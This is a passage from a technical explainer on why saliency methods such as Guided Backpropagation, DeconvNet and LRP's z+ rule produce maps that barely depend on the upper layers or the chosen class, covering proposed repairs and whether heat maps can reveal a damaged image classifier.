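No fixed matrix can reproduce the effect of clipping. In the toy cat-and-dog network, Guided Backpropagation gives the map $(3, -1)$ for cat. If the method multiplied by a fixed matrix, reversing all the signs in the cat row would change the map to $(-3, 1)$. With clipping, the whole signal is removed and the map is $(0, 0)$.

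Sixt and colleagues treat the failure of Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as a separate case. They cite a 2018 theoretical analysis indicating that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the network's decision. The analysis starts with a network whose weights are all random, because the average saliency map can then be calculated.

### Random filters add up to a copy of the image

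The simplest case has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer that computes the logits. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $x_j$ be the pixel values in patch $j$ of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the chosen logit. Apart from a scaling factor, the Guided Backpropagation map is

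$$\sum_j P_j \sum_i \max(0, v_{ij})\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^T x_j > 0]\; w_i.$$

The factor $\max(0, v_{ij})$ is the clipped backward signal. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is the forward ReLU mask, which is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. $P_j$ places the result at the patch's position in the image, where overlapping patches add up.

The inner sum adds up the filters that respond to one patch. To find their average, we can split each filter into a part along the direction of the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether the filter responds depends only on the first part. The second part is equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the part along the patch is an ordinary normal variable $t$, which counts only when it is positive, and its average is

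$$\int_0^\infty t\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dt = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40.$$

With the filters that don't respond counted as zero, the average is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\, \mathbf{1}[w^T x > 0]\big] = \frac{x}{\|x\|\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which is a copy of the patch, scaled to a fixed length. (Averaging over only the filters that respond gives twice this value, but rescaling the map removes the constant.) Since the clipped coefficients are never negative, the copies from different filters reinforce each other. If all the patches have about the same length, the whole map is a scaled copy of the image.

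The copy appears only if the coefficients are non-negative and the forward pass selects the filters:

| Method, without pooling | Coefficients | Filters that count | Average for one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Positive only | Those that respond to the patch | A copy of the patch |
| Gradient | Positive and negative | Those that respond to the patch | Zero |
| DeconvNet | Positive only | All | Zero |

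The gradient adds equal numbers of positive and negative copies of the image patch, so they cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet has positive coefficients but ignores the ReLU mask, so its filters are unrelated to the patch and average to zero.

The calculation also explains why the random weights at the top don't matter. A new set of $v_{ij}$ has the same average after clipping as the old set, so the map is again a copy of the image. This requires the coefficients to be independent of the filters. In a random network they are, but training adjusts both together.

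### Why small filters matter

The copy is an average, and a real network has a limited number of filters. For $N$ filters and patches of $p$ values, the ratio of the copy's size to that of the leftover noise is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{N k}{p}},$$

where $k$ is the number of patches that cover each pixel. This estimate follows from the variance of the terms in the sum.

Suppose the image measures 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, and the network has 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time. Each patch has $p = 147$ values and each pixel lies in about $k = 12$ patches, so the ratio of copy to noise is about 1.5 and the image should be visible. A dense layer connects every neuron to the whole image, so $k = 1$ and $p = 150{,}528$. With 4,096 neurons the ratio is 0.05, which means the noise is about 19 times as large as the copy.

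In an experiment with networks of these sizes and a photograph of a tabby cat, only Guided Backpropagation on the convolutional network produced a recognizable cat, as expected. Guided Backpropagation on the dense network produced noise, as did the gradient and DeconvNet on both networks. More filters or neurons made the Guided Backpropagation maps clearer, but even 70,000 dense neurons on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters on the full-size image. The estimate is about the same for these two cases, 0.76 and 0.74, so it is only a rough guide to what a viewer can recognize.

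### Pooling gives DeconvNet the image

Adding a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network made the cat appear in the DeconvNet map as well, while the other two methods' maps hardly changed. The pooling switches, which depend on the image, cause this change in the DeconvNet map.

Suppose the network pools a filter's responses to two neighbouring patches, $x_1$ and $x_2$, before its ReLU. The signal returns to the first patch if $w^T x_1 > w^T x_2$, or equivalently $w^T (x_1 - x_2) > 0$. Averaged as before, the filter placed at the first patch is therefore a scaled copy of $x_1 - x_2$, and the filter placed at the second is the same pattern with the opposite sign. The pooling switches thus introduce the differences between neighbouring patches, which are largest where the image changes.

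In a deeper random network, each coefficient that reaches the first layer is a sum of many random terms from the layers above, rather than a single weight. If the layers are wide, one weight has almost no effect on whether its neuron is active, so the coefficients are approximately normal, with mean zero, and uncorrelated. Clipping the negative ones to zero gives the coefficients a common positive average, so the calculation for the first layer still applies.

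Maps from a random VGG-16 support this extension. Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the image's fine detail, while the gradient gave noise. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results but with a grid-like texture, perhaps caused by its skip connections. DeconvNet's maps were less clean on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which fits the theory because ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer.

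### What training changes

The independence assumption fails in a trained network. Maps from a random VGG-16 show nearly everything in the photograph, while maps from a trained one show only parts of it. Random filters point in all directions, so about half of them respond to any patch. Trained filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches, and a patch that none of them responds to disappears from the map. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so smooth patches tend to disappear first, and each later convolutional layer removes more.

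This filtering depends on the trained weights but not on the class. The theory explains why with an approximation at VGG-16's first dense layer. The weights into any two of that layer's neurons have almost the same distribution, a narrow bell curve around zero. The theory infers that a Guided Backpropagation map started from either neuron would also be almost the same, and calls this common map $F_{\text{conv}}(x)$. The map for class $k$ is then

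$$\sum_m c_{mk}\, F_{\text{conv}}(x) = F_{\text{conv}}(x) \sum_m c_{mk},$$

where $c_{mk} \geq 0$ is the clipped signal that reaches dense neuron $m$. Only the sum at the end depends on the class, and rescaling the map removes it.

The approximation is the weakest step in the argument. Two neurons with the weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have the same distribution of weights but respond to opposite patterns. Similar distributions lead to similar maps only if the map averages over so many weights that their arrangement hardly matters. That is plausible for a layer with thousands of inputs but unproven, so the evidence for trained networks is mainly experimental.

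One experiment loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up and left the remaining layers random. As the trained part grew from the first convolutional layer to the start of the fifth convolutional block, Guided Backpropagation removed more and more of the image. Loading the remaining trained weights barely changed the map, so it made little difference whether the dense layers were trained or random.

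A second version randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block gave a clean map that showed much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth block gave a clean map with no background. This agrees with the corrected finding that Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers but responds to the lower ones.

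Another test measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet in both a random and a trained VGG-16. In the random network, a large distance is weak evidence about the quality of the explanation, because two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart.

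The last test used an adversarial example, in which changes too small to notice made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. A method that copies the image would behave this way, since the image had hardly changed. The test is weaker evidence that the gradient tracks the class, because Smilkov and colleagues found that gradient maps can change sharply after tiny changes to an image. A fair comparison would need an equally small change that does not change the prediction.

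### Maps that barely depend on the chosen neuron

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi asked in *Salient deconvolutional networks* whether DeconvNet pictures describe the neuron the user selects. They distinguished two inputs to the backward pass: the starting signal, which selects the neuron, and the information saved from the forward pass, which consists of the ReLU masks and pooling switches.

"Salient Deconvolutional Networks" reports an experiment on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, that kept the saved information from one image fixed and changed only the starting signal of the backward pass. The pass began from the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deeper layers. This held for DeconvNet and for DeSaliNet, a hybrid method which uses the same ReLU rule as Guided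 Backpropagation.

The pictures had seemed informative because Zeiler and Fergus ran the backward pass on images they had selected for strongly exciting a neuron. The masks and switches of such an image already contain information about what excites the neuron, so the picture can show a relevant pattern even if the backward pass hardly depends on which neuron was chosen.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same lack of selectivity in gradient maps, even though the distances between gradient maps were large in the VGG-16 test. Both results can be correct because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, while the distance compares individual pixels. Two gradient maps of one photograph share the same masks, so they can both look like a blurry cloud over the same object even when their pixel values are quite different.

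They trained a second network to reconstruct the image from the classifier's output, with and without the saved masks and switches, to measure how much information about the image these contain. Using both gave a reconstruction error 46% lower than using the masks alone and 15% lower than using the switches alone. The switches therefore contain most of this information, which fits their role in DeconvNet.

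The order of importance was different for sharp edges in the map, where clipping the backward signal mattered most, then the ReLU masks, then the pooling switches. With both the clipping and the masks in place, the map stayed clear even when the backward pass ignored the switches and put each value at the centre of its pooling region.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. If each wave keeps its position but its strength is randomized, the outlines in the image remain recognizable. The masks and switches likewise record where filters responded but not how strongly, and a backward pass that starts from random positive numbers still reproduces the image's outlines.

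### Why the maps show edges

Adebayo and colleagues give a simple model in which even the true gradient looks like the output of an edge detector. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\, (w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}.$$

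Here $w * x$ is the filtered image, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the neuron at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 otherwise. The gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through the nine values of $a$ around it. In a uniform region these values are the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons can change, and the gradient changes with it.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, continuing at the same levels on both sides. The filter adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour and subtracts three times its left-hand neighbour. In the dark region the result is $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$, so the neurons are inactive. In the bright region it is $5 + 5 - 15 = -5$, and they are inactive there too. Only the neurons at the fourth and fifth pixels are active, with values of 3 and 7. Their sum has the gradient

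$$(0,\, 0,\, -3,\, -2,\, 2,\, 1,\, 0,\, 0),$$

which is nonzero only around the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the map will show edges, but this depends on the filter. If all its weights are positive and the image has no negative values, every neuron is active, so the gradient is the same at every pixel away from the border.

The example also can't explain why Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient. The final sum sends a signal of 1 to every neuron, so there are no negative signals to clip and the two methods produce the same map. If the sum had random positive and negative weights, the gradient would lose the pattern in noise, while Guided Backpropagation would clip the negative signals and keep much of the pattern. The example shows how the ReLU masks of a convolutional layer encode edges, and the calculation for random filters shows why clipping preserves this information.

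Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output. They then erased everything but the edges from an image and computed the maps again. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the originals. The Guided Grad-CAM result is somewhat uncertain because of the bug in their implementation.

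An edge map can also look like a good explanation. For example, an edge map of a bird photo shows the bird's outline, which people expect a bird classifier to use. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this match invites confirmation bias.

### What the maps still reveal about the network

Guided Backpropagation on a trained network is more selective than an edge detector. A simple detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour marks every horizontal change in brightness, including those in the background, while Guided Backpropagation leaves out some of the background. Its maps therefore contain information about what the trained convolutional layers respond to.

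The maps also reflect the network's architecture. A map that starts from a neuron in a convolutional layer covers only part of the photograph, so the neuron can seem to have picked out that region. Mahendran and Vedaldi traced the limited coverage to the neuron's receptive field, the area of the image connected to it. The visible area fades towards the sides in much the same way when the backward filters are random.

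Their segmentation test measured how well the maps separate an object from its background. They gave each map to GrabCut, a program that refines a rough guess of the foreground, and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Starting guess for GrabCut | Score with AlexNet | Score with VGG-16 |
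|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| DeSaliNet (ReLU rule of Guided Backpropagation) | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DeconvNet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3% | 46.3% |

DeconvNet did little better than the blob, while the gradient and DeSaliNet did about ten percentage points better. Both use the ReLU masks, which DeconvNet ignores, so the masks appear to contain the information about the foreground. DeSaliNet's sharper pictures gave no advantage over the gradient, perhaps because GrabCut works better with a diffuse guess than with a thin outline.

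Only 215 of the 445 object categories in this test were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. The convolutional layers had evidently learned to respond to objects in general, and a map can outline an object well even if the network has no class for it.

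## Maps that do not depend on the class, and attempts to repair them

An attribution method explains the logit of one class, so explaining a different class should normally change the map. Many methods that ignore the upper layers give nearly the same map whichever class they explain, a property called class insensitivity. A tester can check for it by changing only the class, whereas the parameter randomization test changes only the network.

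Under the z+ rule, explaining a different class and re-initializing the last layer have nearly the same effect. The first selects a different column of the last layer's share matrix, $Z_n$, and the second fills the original column with new shares. Either way, the lower layers receive a new starting vector, and if their product has converged to rank 1, they turn it into the same pattern $c$.

A saliency map can depend on the classifier's weights without depending on the class, or the reverse. For example, the gradient of the sum of all the logits is the same for every class, but randomizing the last layer changes it. A method that ignored the classifier and ran a separate cat or dog detector would produce a map that depends on the class but not on the classifier's weights.

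Similar maps for two classes can be correct, because the network may use the same evidence for both, as with two breeds of dog. A network with a single output has no second class to compare, so only the randomization test applies to it.

### Asking about a different class

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Some similarity is expected even for the other methods, because all maps of an image share its ReLU masks.

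In one example, they used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image. They report that, after both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the maps differed by 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences. No viewer could see a difference that small, whether it is a sum over the pixels or an average.

Because a random class may happen to resemble the true one, *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared the maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely. It used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and computed the rank correlation between the two maps at several layers. Excitation Backprop, which uses the z+ rule, and Guided Backpropagation had correlations close to 1 at every layer.

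Rebuffi and colleagues wanted correlations near zero, because the least likely class is not in the picture and its map should be uninformative. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that these methods add up signed values, so their maps reflect what the network has learned, including that evidence for one class can count against another. A negative correlation therefore does not mean that a method is insensitive to the class.

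### Why photographs of single objects hid the problem

Sixt and colleagues say few people noticed the fault partly because MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet label each image with one class. If a photograph contains only a zebra, a map that outlines the main object looks like a good explanation of "zebra". The same map for "elephant" would look wrong, but people rarely ask for it. When a map looks unreasonable, they can also blame the network, since nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

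Tests of localization have the same weakness. In the Pointing Game, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on an object of the target class. Rebuffi and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. The same strategy scores 42.4% on a harder subset, where the object is small and at least one other class is present.

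In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used photographs containing both zebras and elephants. Their version of LRP, which applied the z+ rule above the first layer, highlighted both animals whichever one it was explaining. They also produced a map for each of a network's top three predictions and a fourth map for ten classes chosen at random from its top 100. The four maps were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

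Gu and colleagues attributed the maps' lack of class dependence to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which determine which neurons can receive relevance and are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the toy cat-and-dog network supports their view. Gradient times input uses the same mask for both classes, yet its maps are $(6, -1)$ for cat and $(0, 2)$ for dog. The masks limit which neurons the signal can reach, but they don't determine how much of it each neuron receives.

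### Changing the rule in the dense layers

Dense layers converge fastest, so one repair is to stop using the z+ rule there. Composite LRP, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended in 2020, uses LRP-z or its stabilized version LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. LRP-z is equivalent to gradient times input, so for VGG-16, with its 13 convolutional layers, the map is

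$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^{\alpha\beta} Z_2^{\alpha\beta} \cdots Z_{13}^{\alpha\beta} \left( h \odot \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h} \right).$$

Here $h$ contains the activations that enter the dense layers, and $Z_l^{\alpha\beta}$ is the matrix of LRP-αβ shares. The vector in brackets depends on the class and on all the dense weights.

When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's upper layers, the composite maps changed, but the randomization seemed only to strengthen some parts of the image structure and weaken others. This happened because random backward signals, compared by cosine similarity, stayed distinct through the dense layers and began to align as soon as the convolutional rule took over.

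Convergence in the convolutional layers happens mostly within each region of the image. If it is complete within each region, the map is approximately

$$R^{(0)} \approx \sum_p s_p(k)\, c_p,$$

where $p$ is a position on the grid below the dense layers, $s_p(k)$ is the total relevance that arrives there for class $k$, and $c_p$ is the pattern of pixels that the lower layers produce from that position. The upper layers can change every $s_p(k)$, including its sign, but they can't change $c_p$.

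Suppose 70% of a region's relevance always goes to the outline of an ear, 20% to the fur and 10% to the background. If the region receives a relevance of 10 for one class, these parts get 7, 2 and 1. If it receives only 4 for another class, they get 2.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The region is dimmer for the second class, but the ear is still its brightest part, even if that class depends on the fur. The map can therefore show which animal supported a class, but its fine detail does not reliably show which feature of the animal did.

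Composite LRP helps less on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that it still converged across the image. An averaging layer sends the same gradient vector to every position of the last 7 by 7 grid, and the overlapping convolutions on that grid then mix the regions.

### Subtracting a second map

Gu and colleagues proposed Contrastive LRP, which computes a map $R$ for the chosen class and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for its opposite, and keeps only the positive part of the difference:

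$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\, R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

CLRP1 and CLRP2 construct the opposite of the chosen class in different ways. CLRP1 divides the chosen class's score equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 reverses the signs of the chosen class's weights in the last layer. In both versions, the map for the class and the map for its opposite start with the same total relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

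In the toy network, the z+ maps are $(4, 1)$ for cat and $(4/3, 2/3)$ for dog. For cat, CLRP1 sends the cat score of 5 through the dog logit, which gives $(10/3, 5/3)$. Subtracting this from the cat map and setting the negative value to zero leaves $(2/3, 0)$. The same steps for dog leave $(0, 4/15)$. The maps now highlight different inputs, in agreement with gradient times input.

Excitation Backprop already had a contrastive version. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) treats each neuron's relevance as the probability that it wins a competition to explain the output. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes the contrastive version as one that cancels the winners common to both signals and amplifies those that distinguish the class. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, it changes the starting signal below the last layer to

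$$r = (Z_n^+ - N_n^+)\, v_k,$$

where $Z_n^+$ contains the z+ shares of the last layer, and $N_n^+$ contains the shares computed after reversing the signs of its weights. If three neurons have activations of 1 and weights of 3, 1 and −2 to the class, their z+ shares are $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. Reversing the weights gives $(0, 0, 1)$, so the signal is $(0.75, 0.25, -1)$.

This is essentially the same calculation as CLRP2. All the layers below apply fixed matrices, so subtracting the signals at the top gives the same result as subtracting the finished maps, apart from the final clipping and a constant factor.

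Neither method solves the underlying problem. The starting signal sums to zero because both sets of shares sum to 1. A fully converged product of z+ matrices turns every signal into the pattern $c$ multiplied by the signal's total, so this signal would produce a blank map. The subtraction removes the shared pattern, so the contrastive map contains only the differences that the lower layers haven't yet erased.

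In the four-layer example with the matrix $A$, the difference between the two classes' maps is only about $(0.008, -0.008)$, but rescaling it for display would make it look as strong as any other map. With enough dense layers, the difference would be smaller than the rounding error. Sixt and colleagues warn that adding fully connected layers would make contrastive Excitation Backprop insensitive to the class across the whole image again.

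Differences between regions survive best because convolutions erase them slowly. Suppose the map for "zebra" places 55% of its relevance on the zebra and 45% on the elephant, and the map for "elephant" does the reverse. The original maps look similar, but subtracting one from the other and clipping the result leaves only one animal. This matches the pictures from Gu and colleagues, whose contrastive maps separated zebras from elephants even in a photograph with a herd of each. The detail within each animal can still be the fixed pattern $c_p$.

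Some of the evidence for the gain is good. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the contrastive version raised Excitation Backprop's Pointing Game score on ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 90.7% on all images, and from 71.5% to 82.2% on the harder ones, which contain competing objects. The gain was larger on the harder images, as we would expect if the subtraction helps the map select the right object. Contrastive Excitation Backprop also had the correlation closest to zero when they compared maps for the most and least likely classes.

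Gu and colleagues also made saliency maps for eight neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer, using a photograph of a toyshop. LRP gave nearly identical maps, while CLRP2 often highlighted different toys, such as the lion, the gorilla and the panda. The maps marked places that mattered to particular neurons, since covering a 9 by 9 patch at the brightest point of a neuron's map greatly reduced that neuron's activation, often more than it reduced the activations of the other seven.

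Their main ablation test is less convincing. They covered the brightest point of the map for the true class in each of 50,000 ImageNet images and measured the average drop in that class's activation. On AlexNet, the drop was 0.162 for LRP, 0.209 for CLRP1 and 0.203 for CLRP2. On VGG-16, the differences were smaller, with drops of 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391. Guided Backpropagation had the largest drop on VGG-16, 0.448, even though it is nearly class-insensitive, so this test is a poor measure of class sensitivity.

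Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps remain similar for similar classes. The subtraction also changes what the maps show, because it removes any pixel that supports the chosen class and its opposite equally. A map for "zebra" therefore shows what favours that class over the alternatives, and it can omit evidence the network needs to recognize a zebra.

### Letting the classes compete for pixels

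Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, repair gradient times input, which copies the input into its maps, although it doesn't converge to rank 1. Their method, Competitive Gradient times Input (CGI), computes a score $x_i\, \partial f_j / \partial x_i$ for every pixel $i$ and class $j$. In the map for a chosen class, CGI keeps that class's score at a pixel if the score is positive and the highest of any class, or negative and the lowest. It sets all other pixels in the map to zero.

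The comparison between classes relies on completeness, meaning that the scores for a class sum to its logit, so scores for different classes are in the same units. Gradient times input satisfies completeness exactly in a ReLU network without biases. Gupta and Arora found that the sum of the scores was still roughly proportional to the logit in VGG-19, which has biases.

They argue that random weights make the scores random, so each of $k$ classes has an equal chance of winning a pixel and the map becomes almost blank. They put the chance of keeping a pixel at $1/k$, but their rule lets a class win with either the highest or the lowest score. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance is

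$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right).$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this is 0.2%, and the map is indeed nearly blank. The figure rises to about 20% for ten classes and 75% for two, so the repair would do little for a classifier that only distinguishes "diseased" from "healthy".

Trained networks should keep more of the map, because a large logit requires the gradient and the input to be correlated. The scores also tend to be concentrated in a few pixels. If each class has most of its score in 20% of the pixels, and the locations are unrelated between classes, two classes compete in only 4% of the pixels. On VGG-19, Gupta and Arora found that CGI maps were comparable in quality to gradient-times-input maps, and that re-initializing any layer made the CGI maps almost blank.

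They also added competition to LRP and report that this version passed the tests. With the z+ rule, however, a pass could be misleading. In the toy network, cat has the higher z+ score at both inputs, so cat keeps its whole map of $(4, 1)$ and dog gets $(0, 0)$. Yet gradient times input gives dog a score of 2 at the second input and cat a score of −1.

The same would happen in any fully converged network, where the map for class $k$ is $f_k(x)\,c$, so the class with the largest logit would win every pixel. Randomizing the last layer would usually give a different class the largest logit, so the original class's map would turn blank and the method would pass the sanity check. But the trained network's map would still be the pattern $c$, which contains no detail from the upper layers.

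### Adjusting the network first

Rebuffi and colleagues propose a repair that can be added to any of these methods. Before computing the map, it takes one small training step towards the class in question:

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss for that class, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.001 in the class-sensitivity test. Training the network towards a class that is absent from the image should disrupt that class's map. For nearly all the methods tested, this training step weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes.

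The resulting map describes the adjusted network, which isn't quite the one the user wants to explain. Under the z+ rule, the adjusted network's share matrices are also non-negative, so the rank-1 theorem still applies.

In the randomization test on a photograph of an Irish terrier, the step also meant that the cascade had to randomize more layers before it scrambled the map. This may be because the training step partly restores the class in the damaged network. A repair can therefore make a method more sensitive to the class but less sensitive to randomized weights.

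### The same fault in a 2026 method

New methods can reintroduce non-negative matrices for other reasons. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, $g$ and $h$, whose difference $g - h$ equals the original output. They argue that such networks are easier to explain because positive and negative contributions can't cancel inside them.

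The split starts by writing each weight matrix as $W = W^+ - W^-$, where both parts are non-negative. Each layer then has two streams of activations, $a^+$ and $a^-$, and the next layer computes

$$z^+ = W^+ a^+ + W^- a^-, \qquad z^- = W^- a^+ + W^+ a^-.$$

The new activations are $\max(z^+, z^-)$ and $z^-$. Their difference is $\max(z^+ - z^-,\, 0)$, which is the output of the original ReLU.

SplitLRP applies LRP-ε with a tiny ε to this pair of networks. On an ordinary network, that rule behaves much like gradient times input. Here all the weights are non-negative, so the rule divides relevance as the z+ rule does, and the backward pass is again a product of non-negative matrices. DeepLIFT also passes signals between two streams, but it keeps the minus signs.

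Zimmermann and Loho randomized VGG-16's last three feed-forward layers and compared the maps before and after. They also tested SplitGrad, which uses the gradients of the split networks, and SplitCAM, which multiplies such gradients by activations. The table gives the ranges over the versions they tested:

| Method | Rank correlation | Edge-histogram correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.999–1.000 | 0.994–0.998 | 0.446–0.562 |
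| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM | 0.096–0.729 | 0.724–0.804 | 0.148–0.319 |
| SplitGrad | 0.149–0.711 | 0.677–0.795 | 0.091–0.306 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order after the randomization. Its SSIM was only about 0.5, which a change in the overall scale of the map's values could explain. If we ignore SSIM's small constants, multiplying a map by a positive number $s$ gives an SSIM of $\left(2s/(1+s^2)\right)^2$, which is 0.5 for $s = 0.41$. The rank correlation would still be 1, as expected for a converged method.

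Zimmermann and Loho attribute the insensitivity to exploding gradients, caused by the non-negative weights. Large gradients alone can't explain it, since, as they note, LRP normalizes relevance at every layer. Convergence to rank 1 is a better explanation because it accounts for the unchanged pattern.

It also explains why SplitCAM and SplitGrad did change. Both subtract a multiple α of the product of the absolute weight matrices from the split gradients, which removes much of what all the signals share. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is proportional to the original network's gradient. Lowering α to 0.4, and so moving away from the true gradient, made SplitCAM less sensitive to the randomized layers. With no other setting changed, the rank correlation rose from 0.096 to 0.389.

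According to the paper, SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed substantially more than all the baselines, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. Its figures support this only for SSIM. Gradient times input had a lower rank correlation than every version of SplitCAM and SplitGrad, and the plain gradient had a much lower edge-histogram correlation.

SplitLRP nevertheless scored 87.1% in the Pointing Game on VGG-16, compared with 68.0% for the better of two LRP-γ versions. The test used ImageNet photographs and covered only the labelled object, so a map could score well without depending on the class.

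## Can a heat map reveal a damaged model?

A heat map that ignores the upper layers can hide some faults in a model but reveal others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and three co-authors sorted faults by where they enter a classifier's training and use, then tested a wide range of attribution methods on examples of each kind.

### Faults in the data, the model and the input

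Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize a loss $L$ on inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The trained classifier then computes $f_\theta(x)$ for each new input $x$. The researchers call a fault data contamination if it is in the training set, model contamination if it is in the parameters, and test-time contamination if it is in the new input.

| Category | Example | Expression |
|---|---|---|
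| Data contamination, inputs | Every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{spurious}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
| Data contamination, labels | Some training photographs of dogs have the label "bird" | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}; \theta)$ |
| Model contamination | A bug re-initializes some weights before the model is in use | $f_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x_{\text{test}})$ |
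| Test-time contamination | The input is unlike anything in the training set (out of distribution) | $f_\theta(x_{\text{OOD}})$ |

Bad training data can affect every layer, because training adjusts all the weights together, but a bug in the code that loads a model can damage only one layer. Upper-layer invariance is most directly a problem for detecting local faults like this.

### Re-initializing VGG-16 from the top

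To simulate model contamination, the researchers ran the top-down cascade on an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 and compared each new map with the original for 200 images. Besides SSIM and rank correlation, they computed the distance between the two maps divided by the original map's length, $\|e_{\text{orig}} - e_{\text{rand}}\| / \|e_{\text{orig}}\|$.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were invariant to the higher layers, both by eye and by the scores. So were maps from LRP-SPAF, a ready-made combination of LRP rules in the iNNvestigate software package. However, Sixt and colleagues saw some regions of composite LRP maps brighten and others dim, so "invariant" may be slightly too strong for LRP-SPAF.

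The methods that did better fall into two groups. The first contains the gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image), LIME and SHAP. The second contains Integrated Gradients, LRP-z and LRP-ε, which all resemble gradient times input. The paper also puts Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in the second group, although the researchers left it out of the VGG-16 experiment because it took too much computation.

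The paper's abstract describes the invariant methods as "ineffective for diagnosing model contamination", but its discussion states only that they might not be effective.

### From invariance to a missed fault

A heat map can reveal damage only if it looks different for a healthy model and a damaged one. The invariant maps look the same whether or not the upper layers are damaged, so they can't reveal damage there.

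The requirement is a matter of logic. Suppose a person or a program looks only at the map and decides whether to raise an alarm. If the healthy and damaged models produce identical maps, then

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{damaged}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{healthy}).$$

A viewer who rejects 5% of healthy models will also reject 5% of damaged ones, and training in reading heat maps will not help them tell the two apart.

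In practice the maps are only nearly identical. A program with a stored map from the healthy model could detect a difference in the fourth decimal place, and under the z+ rule the sum of the scores gives the logit. But anyone with access to the healthy model can compare the logits or the weights directly. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) divides VGG-16's parameters into 450 blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each, without using images or heat maps. After random noise altered some parameters, the fingerprints located the tampering with over 99% accuracy.

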